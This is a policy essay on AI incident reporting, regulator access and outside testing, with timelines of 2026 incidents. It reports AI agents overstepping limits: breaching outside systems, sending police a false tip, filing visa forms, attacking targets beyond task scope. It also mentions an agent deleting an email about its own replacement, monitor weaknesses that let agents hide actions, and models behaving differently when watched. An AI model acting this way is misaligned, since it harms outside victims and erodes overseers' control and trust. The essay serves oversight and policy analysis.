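*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, suggests varying a report's level of detail depending on whether it will be published, used to reproduce the event or used in a court case. It also recommends replacing narrative with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. The categories are meant to protect privacy, but they would also keep dangerous details out of circulation. The paper acknowledges that coarser reports contain less information. If two companies each ticked a box for "filter defeated", an investigator with no other details could not tell whether they had suffered the same attack.

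Dividing up the information therefore works only if someone in government can understand and assess the sensitive part. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have strong information security, technical competence, independence, and the authority and resources to act. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better suited than a single AI regulator to receive reports in their fields.

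The channel must also be secure, and fast for urgent findings. Kolt and colleagues recommend protecting reports in transit with the same high-level security that experts advise developers to use internally. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Until a regulator has a comparable channel, it could receive only the score, and its specialists could go to the provider to read the model's answers.

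## The view that regulators should find risks through outside testing

The provider of the invented model Marram knew about the virus result because it had tested for it. If Marram could also sabotage a waterworks but nobody had tested for that, the provider could file every report on time and in good faith without disclosing the risk.

A disclosure duty relies on the provider to run tests, understand the results and describe them accurately. Heavy penalties put pressure on the provider to describe its results accurately, but they do much less about tests it never ran or results it misread. People who favour outside testing conclude that a regulator needs its own access to the model.

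Outside testers find flaws that developers miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought that the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with another technique and got past those defences in about half of its attempts. A more hurried tester might have stopped at the first conclusion and reported nothing serious.

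### Tests by governments and independent groups

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several developers, sometimes before release. OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary.

AISI's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, shows what this access can reveal. The researchers gave the model a security task in a simulated environment and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

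AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack, though it often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor who refused might have prevented some of the attacks, so the attack rate may partly reflect how AISI set up the replies.

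OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. In one of its simulations, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results can be right because the tests put the models in different situations. But an official who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the newer model was safer. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

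The AISI result has limits too. Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed that its surroundings were simulated. The test also ran with the classifiers off, so it measured what the model would do without an important safeguard. That is useful to a regulator worried about stolen weights or a broken filter, but it is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use.

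In December 2026, AISI published the results of a capability test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over a hardened, simulated company network in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had expected the test to defeat models for much longer. It shared the findings with the prime minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*, so the British government could learn of the capability from its own testers. GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks before AISI published the results.

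These results do not show that the models can take over any well-defended company. The simulated network had no security staff to respond to an attack, AISI had turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Failure in a test is also hard to interpret. AISI found that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a model that fails may have failed only because it reached the limit.

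Testing can itself cause harm. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A law that required dangerous models to be tested in more laboratories would also have to ensure that those laboratories were secure.

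Independent groups can sometimes test models that have no outside users. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### The AI Office's legal powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission three ways to investigate a model without waiting for its provider to volunteer information. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the AI Office exercises these powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

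Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons but does not have to show that any harm has occurred. Evidence will be difficult to obtain. Experts can experiment with a model that is on public sale, but for an unreleased one they would probably depend on a leak or on documents that the Commission had obtained.

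Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a provider. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' analyses. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These requests are a good way to obtain test reports that a company has kept to itself, but they can't provide results for tests that nobody has run.

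Article 92 goes furthest by letting the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when documents are not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. It can fine a provider for refusing access, which may include access to the source code. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

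The doubt about whether the Act covers unreleased models affects all three powers. The legal commentator Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act's duties begin only when a model goes on the market. If so, the Commission would have trouble using these powers on a model that is never released.

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, announced the requests on LinkedIn.

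One set of requests covered how companies protect their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release. Another, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission did not name the recipients, and the requests followed well-publicised incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In this case the Commission knew what to ask about partly because something had already gone wrong.

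Three months earlier, the Commission had been in a much weaker position. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to selected partners. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company by May 2026 and still had no access, although UK AISI had tested the model. A Commission spokesman would not say whether it had asked for access. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed.

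The dispute suggests that a testing body with experienced staff and good relations with developers can learn more than a larger authority that has neither. It does not show that the powers in Article 92 fail, because they did not yet apply. Journalists also asked how the Commission would stop unauthorized people from using its access, and the spokesman gave no specifics. A provider could reasonably want an answer before giving a new group of officials access to a dangerous model.

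The Commission has since begun building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, a German trade publication citing a report by Heise. The Commission said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments but did not say which models it would test. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

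An outside laboratory usually tests the version of a model that the developer sends. An evaluator based at the developer's offices can also learn how the company trained the model, which results worried its researchers, and whether its internal monitoring works.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy it will pay directly. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

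The non-profits have negotiated different terms. The table compares the arrangement described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) with two at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the first, a pilot that preceded the pledges. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the second, which is one of the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

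| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Announced in October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, agreed in November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
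| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories, and METR can say whether it thinks the redactions were justified | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators disclosing the redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

The OpenAI pilot found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Nobody could have found these by questioning a public chatbot. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

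thezvi welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo receives selected material, and can only publish what employees tell it if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which at least tells readers that there is a gap.

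The size of the outside team is another problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell may have a commercial interest, since his firm sells security services, but six people probably could not read everything that Anthropic's risk staff produce and also run their own tests.

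Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators do not work for the regulator. The terms reported so far cover what they may publish and include no duty to warn an authority. If METR found a result like Marram's at Anthropic, a regulator might first read about it in METR's report. Embedding would be more useful to regulators if the contract let evaluators take an urgent finding to a named agency at once.

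### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees may know about a danger that their company has decided not to report. California's SB 53 protects some of them if they speak up before anyone is hurt. It bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

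The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who happened to see Marram's virus result might have to rely on more general laws. Those laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct, and discovering a dangerous capability is not illegal. Current and former AI company employees made this complaint in a 2024 open letter, which *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes.

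SB 53's list of recipients does not include independent evaluators. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that fear spreads, evaluators who depend on candid conversations with staff will learn less.

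The EU's AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, and EU law protects people who report infringements of the AI Act. But a provider can know of a serious risk without infringing the Act, so someone with worrying test results might not know whether they would be protected.

Wasil and colleagues propose a less dramatic way to reach the same people. A government agency would regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. Because the interviews would be routine, researchers could talk to officials without standing out or having to decide to become whistleblowers. The interviewer could ask which result had surprised people most, or which test they would run if they had another month. The answers might reveal suspicions too tentative for a formal report. The interviews would not help much if the company had coached its staff or the interviewer could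 not understand the answers.

METR, an outside reviewer, interviewed key Anthropic employees and saw internal documents when it reviewed the company's pilot risk report in 2025. The AI Office can interview people when it inspects the providers of certain AI systems, as Mondaq explains, but Articles 91 and 92 give it no express power to do so when it investigates a general-purpose model.

### Victims and public databases

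People outside the company can report how a model has affected them. The AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a separate channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. Downstream providers also have a legal right to complain that the model's provider has broken the Act, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an Article 91 request.

These channels could help with small, scattered losses. The dozen firms whose purchasing agents paid a nonexistent supplier each lost only a few hundred euros, so they had little reason to investigate. If several of them complained to the AI Office, it could notice that they all used the same model and ask the provider for its logs. But the firms would first have to suspect the model and know that the AI Office wanted to hear from them.

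Public databases such as the AI Incident Database can bring together reports from many countries. Much of their material comes from the press, which is more likely to cover a dramatic failure than a common one, and they cannot include private test results until somebody makes them public. For risks that have not yet caused harm, these databases are mainly useful for suggesting what to test next. AISI concluded from its work on Astra that information about earlier incidents, some of which victims or journalists had noticed first, was valuable for assessing how a model behaves.

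### Access and knowing where to look

Most of these routes still depend on the provider, which has to tell outside testers that a model exists, give them the right version, and decide whether to switch off the filters. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November 2026 that much safety testing still happens inside the companies. A developer could hide a dangerous model by never offering it for testing.

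A legislature can remove the need for the provider's consent. It could require companies to register large models during training, as the EU partly does, and extend a power like Article 92 to models used only internally. A regulator could then demand access to Marram in May, before its release, even if the provider objected.

Supporters of disclosure duties reply that the regulator would still not know where to look. The simulated office assistant described earlier deleted an email about its replacement in three of 200 runs. A tester who had that scenario would need about 200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deletion, since 1 − 0.985^200 is roughly 0.95. A tester without it might have to run a thousand scenarios 200 times each, or 200,000 runs in total. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's December test, the first search would cost about $34,000 and the second about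 $34 million. Office simulations should be much cheaper than the attacks on a company network in that test, but the second search would still cost a thousand times as much as the first.

The provider may not know where to look either. OpenAI had far more access to Astra than AISI did, yet its tests still made the model look better than AISI's did. But AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, and it regards finding failures that no previous model has shown as an "urgent and open technical question". Even a regulator with full legal access would find such failures more easily with a tip from someone who had seen the first sign.

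## Who found out first in the cases of 2026

The case for a disclosure duty rests on the assumption that the provider's staff are usually the first to see signs of a danger. The incidents of 2026 are a partial test of this. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised action during training or testing, according to TechRadar, and about half of these affected someone outside the company. The table gives the known dates for seven cases that affected outsiders.

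| Case | Event | Provider discovered it | Provider told victim or authority | Made public | Noticed first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By October | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
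| An Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic agents file 20 US visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report | Unknown |
| A Meta model breaches outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July or August | Unknown |

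The dates for the attack on Hugging Face and for Anthropic's three breaches come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Philadelphia police gave the dates for the false tip, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The visa dates are less certain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts one form in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2025, but 2025 is probably a misprint, because Hoefer says the filings ran across May and August.

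### Being first when nobody else is looking

The provider knew first in four of the five cases where the order is known, with little sign that anyone else was close to finding out. The two breached organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, because their website had flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. A spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* that the State Department did not process the visa forms because they were incomplete.

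Outside defences sometimes limited the damage without anyone realising that an AI model had caused it. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a model published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automatic security removed the software after about an hour. To anyone outside Anthropic and its testing partner, it looked like ordinary malware. Similarly, the spam filter in Philadelphia kept a false lead out of a murder inquiry, which also meant that no detective would wonder where the lead had come from.

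Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to notice an attack. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to a timeline summarised by the blogger Philipp Dubach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, says the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but it did not know which model the agents were running on until OpenAI came forward. If Hugging Face had reported the attack to an AI regulator on 16 July, the regulator would not have known which provider to question.

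OpenAI had evidence of the danger weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its internal teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using the board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the problems they had found and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

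Hugging Face was first to notice the attack, but OpenAI had had signs of the hazard for about six weeks. This supports the claim that providers get the earliest evidence, but casts some doubt on whether they recognise it. A duty to report near misses might have brought the May observation to a regulator before the agents attacked anyone, but only if the team that made it had recognised it as a near miss and told the people who file reports.

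Outsiders sometimes notice first even when the lapse is in the provider's own systems. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access had been open for several weeks before the tip, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that the research laboratory Transluce recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the website of the US Department of Education. Transluce could see what the agents did but could only presume that they were connected to OpenAI, the same difficulty Hugging Face had.

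### Where the time went

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts. The discovery delay ends when the provider finds out, the notice delay ends when the provider tells a victim or an authority, and the publication delay covers the rest. Most reporting deadlines start when the provider discovers the incident, so they limit the notice delay.

The false tip in Philadelphia is the easiest case to break into stages, because all four dates are known. The discovery delay was 72 days, the notice delay nine and the publication delay two. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident, which they put at two months, "unacceptable". Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, assuming it covered such an event, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of on 7 October. Immediate notice after discovery would have saved nine of the 81 days between the false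 tip and the notice to the police.

Anthropic also took far longer to discover its three breaches than to report them. The earliest incidents happened in April, so at least 85 days passed before the company found them on 24 July. It then took three days to notify the organisations and three more to publish. When it published, it was still trying to reach one of the victims, and a deadline would not have made that easier.

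A reporting deadline would have made the most difference in Australia. OpenAI discovered the breach of the Medicare portal, a website of the country's public health insurance scheme, in August and told the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward by at least a week and perhaps by more than five weeks.

Those weeks matter because organisations eventually delete the logs that record a breach. The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the federal guidance writes in TechRadar that organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If the portal's operator kept its logs for 90 days, investigators had six days to copy the records of what the agents had done.

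TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's May breaches, but that figure doesn't show when Google found out about them. A reporting duty could have saved almost all of that time if Google knew within days and kept quiet until a journalist asked, but would have saved almost none if Google learned of the breaches in September. Until Google publishes when it found out, nobody can use its case as evidence for or against a deadline, and the same is true of Meta's.

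### What shortens the discovery delay

Anthropic had evidence of its three breaches in its own test transcripts as soon as they happened. It began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which involved a breach. The company acknowledged that monitoring the tests in real time, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, would have helped it find the problem sooner.

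How soon a provider finds an incident also depends on where it looks first. Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests in which the model was not supposed to have internet access. It then extended the search to tests that deliberately allowed access, and within those it looked for serious incidents before minor ones. The model that sent the false tip was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so its test came late in the search. Anthropic found the tip more than two months after starting the review, although the model had sent it only five days before the review began.

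An undiscovered problem can also happen again. According to the police, when Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, it ended the automated testing process that had produced the tip, so the process may have been running all summer. If the probable dates of the visa forms are right, the agents filed one in May and 19 more in August. If Anthropic had found the first within a month, it could have prevented the rest.

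A duty to report can shorten the discovery delay even though it does not make anyone read transcripts, because one company's report can prompt another to check its own systems. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. It was looking by 23 July, and by 24 July it had found breaches dating back to April. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that reports help uncover risks the reporting company doesn't know about.

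The effect would have been larger if the first report had come sooner. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May, and a regulator had passed a short warning to other developers that week, Anthropic might have examined its own test environments in early June. That would have been too late to prevent the incidents in April, but one of Anthropic's three cases happened in June, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. A regulator that only filed the reports would not have this effect. Companies could also warn one another without any law, through the Frontier Model Forum or by publishing, as OpenAI eventually did.

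In each of Anthropic's cases, publication came within three days of notice. A duty to report to a regulator would not have shortened this delay, since many such reports are confidential. A short delay is also justified because it gives victims time to change their passwords and repair their systems. Anthropic also withheld the names of the outside organisations in its October report, partly because some of them asked it to. The public learned about Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement.

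### The date on which a company "knew"

A deadline that runs from discovery depends on when the company discovered the problem, and the company's own account is often the only evidence of that. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But it had arguably discovered a reportable problem on 5 July, when it opened a security incident, or on 27 June, when the alert led staff to the message board. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, 8 July or 30 June respectively, and the last two dates are before the attack.

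In a letter from Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had observed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. They also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The first question repeated one from an earlier letter, which they said Anthropic's response had not addressed. Anthropic had stated publicly that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the review, but someone at either company could have seen signs of it earlier without understanding them. If someone saw strange traffic in May and ignored it, the discovery was delayed partly because that person did not pass on the information. A clear internal duty to escalate could reduce such delays.

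The White House's response to Anthropic's October disclosures focused on notification. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported on 9 October that the incidents involving government systems had prompted the administration to demand immediate disclosure. The new Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying victims and repairing the harm was "not optional", though PJ Media notes that its statement did not specify penalties for failing to report. According to Hoefer, the task force later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing an incident reporting process for laboratories. A fast reporting channel to Washington could remove most of the week or two between Anthropic's discovery of the visa forms and its call to the State Department, but it would not shorten the months before the discovery.

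### Findings with no victim and no witness

All seven cases in the table affected somebody else's systems, so at least one outsider had a chance of noticing, which is not true of a dangerous capability. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a cyber-capable model it had restricted to selected partners, in April 2026 and made a version of it widely available on 9 June (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). No break-in had alerted anyone to the capability. Anthropic necessarily knew about it first because it had built the model and controlled who could test it.

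The company's findings on biology are similar. In a report quoted by WDBO, an Orlando radio station, Anthropic said its older models had lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known biological weapons. The evidence for its current models was less certain, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot make that same assurance". It therefore restricted a much wider range of research questions. Anthropic could reach that conclusion without anyone being harmed, and no hospital or police force could have reached it independently.

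Safeguards can also fail without leaving any evidence outside the company. The Next Web's article describes 133 million conversations with contractors that Anthropic ran while its biological weapons filters were off. The public learned this from a later Anthropic safety report, which also corrected the company's previous one. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, another Anthropic report, from August 2026, describes an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company intends to use only internally. Without Anthropic's report, outsiders might not know that the model exists.

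For this kind of risk, providers know first almost by definition, but outsiders cannot measure how quickly providers pass the information on. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but outsiders do not know when a researcher first saw an alarming result. A reporting duty like the one in the Moran bill would have gained very little if that was two days before the announcement, but if it was two months before, the government would have had most of that time to prepare. The provider's records contain the date, and a regulator could require providers to include it in their reports.

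### What the AI Office had heard by November

The EU's AI Office was already receiving incident reports from companies while these cases were coming to light. On 9 November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that the office still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

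Three days earlier, on 6 November, the AI Office had sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* gives Virkkunen's summary of what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incident had happened in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

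These are basic facts, and a regulator that still has to ask for them in November has probably been receiving reports one at a time, without a common format for adding them up. The Commission had also sent its first round of requests, in August, to the two companies and several Chinese firms, as Virkkunen confirmed in Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). All the companies had answered, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Virkkunen said the Commission could open formal investigations later.

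Virkkunen's remarks support two explanations for the gaps. Companies may have known about incidents and not reported them, perhaps because they thought the law did not require it, in which case the Commission needs a wider duty or stricter enforcement. Or they may not have known, in which case the Commission needs them to monitor their agents better. The dates in Anthropic's cases favour the second explanation. The Medicare breach partly supports the first, at least in Australia, because OpenAI knew about it for at least 10 days before telling the government. She did not say which cases the Commission had read about in the press, or whether a company's report arrived later. The questions she listed did not include when each company discovered its incidents, though the written requests may have asked for this.

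### Cases that have not come to light

These cases are a poor sample of all the risks that providers discover, so four out of five is not an estimate of how often providers know first. The cases became public because a victim, a journalist or the provider itself disclosed them. A TechRadar article counts more than 80 incidents by adding documented instances to the laboratories' own reports, while the laboratories have formally disclosed roughly 30. A company that found a dangerous capability and told nobody would not appear in either count.

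The way companies searched also shaped what they found. Anthropic looked for transcripts in which a model could have reached the internet. That search was bound to find agents interfering with other people's websites, but it would not have found a model that gave a tester subtly wrong advice, or one that behaved well only when it noticed it was being watched. In addition, all the incidents in the table whose setting is known arose in training or testing, where the provider has full transcripts. When a criminal misuses a released model, the provider may see only a few innocent-looking questions, and the victim or the police may well know first.

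Future delays may be shorter or longer than the measured ones. Anthropic's review cleared a backlog of transcripts that nobody had examined, and a company that monitors its agents continuously should find new incidents much sooner. But the incidents that take longest to discover are still missing from the record. If an agent had sent another false tip on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, and the company had again needed 72 days to find it, nobody would have known until 20 December.

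## Whether a reporting trigger can be precise enough

A deadline that runs from discovery works only if a company can tell which discoveries count. The Frontier Model Forum prefers triggers based on harm partly because it expects open-ended criteria to produce inconsistent reports. But harm can be hard to recognise too. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) looked at the part of the EU definition that covers infringements of fundamental rights obligations. Before a developer could apply it, someone would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in the developer's data.

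California's thresholds for a catastrophe, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, are much more precise. But a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law can base a reporting duty on the computing power used to train a model, a test score, the company's judgement that the model has crossed a risk threshold, or an observed event.

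| Trigger | How certain it is | How early it comes | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High, because the company can calculate it | Before training ends, and sometimes before it starts | Stop just below the threshold, or get more capability from less computation |
| Test score | Fairly high, if the rule fixes the test | Possibly months before release | Test late or half-heartedly, or repeat the test and report the lowest score |
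| Judgement about a risk threshold | Low | When the company makes up its mind | Set the threshold high, or put off the decision |
| Observed event | High for what happened, lower for why | After the event, sometimes long after | Keep few logs, or leave them unread |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check but the least reliable indicator of danger, so it is better for deciding which companies must report than what they must report.

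A test score measures the danger more directly, but the rule has to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget for each attempt, whether the safeguards are on, and which score counts. Suppose companies must report any model that scores 10% or more, and a model succeeds in 12% of attempts on average. In a test of 50 attempts, it has about a 27% chance of scoring below 10%. If the company runs the test three times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that this score is below 10% rises to 61%. If the rule requires the company to pool all 150 attempts, the chance falls to about 19%.

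A company using its judgement can consider things that a single score leaves out, such as the strength of the safeguards or one alarming transcript. But two careful companies may judge the same evidence differently, and each decides for itself when it has enough evidence.

People can usually confirm from logs that an event happened, but only if someone reads them. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, and the company did not discover this until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that discovering such events can also be expensive.

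### Five events under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to the same five events. Only the EU's and California's are law. The Moran bill is pending, and the federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary.

| Event | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 | Moran bill | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a test, a model gives strong help with a biological-weapon task | No | No | Probably | No |
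| In ordinary use, a model deceives its monitor | No | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| An agent leaves its test environment and harms nobody | No | No, unless it deceived its developer | Doubtful | Probably |
| A thief steals a model's weights | Doubtful | No, until someone is killed or injured | Yes | No |
| A model contributes to one person's death | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if an agent's uninstructed actions led to it |

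Under the Moran bill, whether the biological test result must be reported depends on who the model helps. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers "uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities", at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A developer can only be sure that a result meets this description if it knows how far such people would get without the model. If it has graded the model's answers but never compared novices using the model with novices using a search engine, it could reasonably be unsure whether to report. The rule would be clearer if it named a test and the score that triggers a report.

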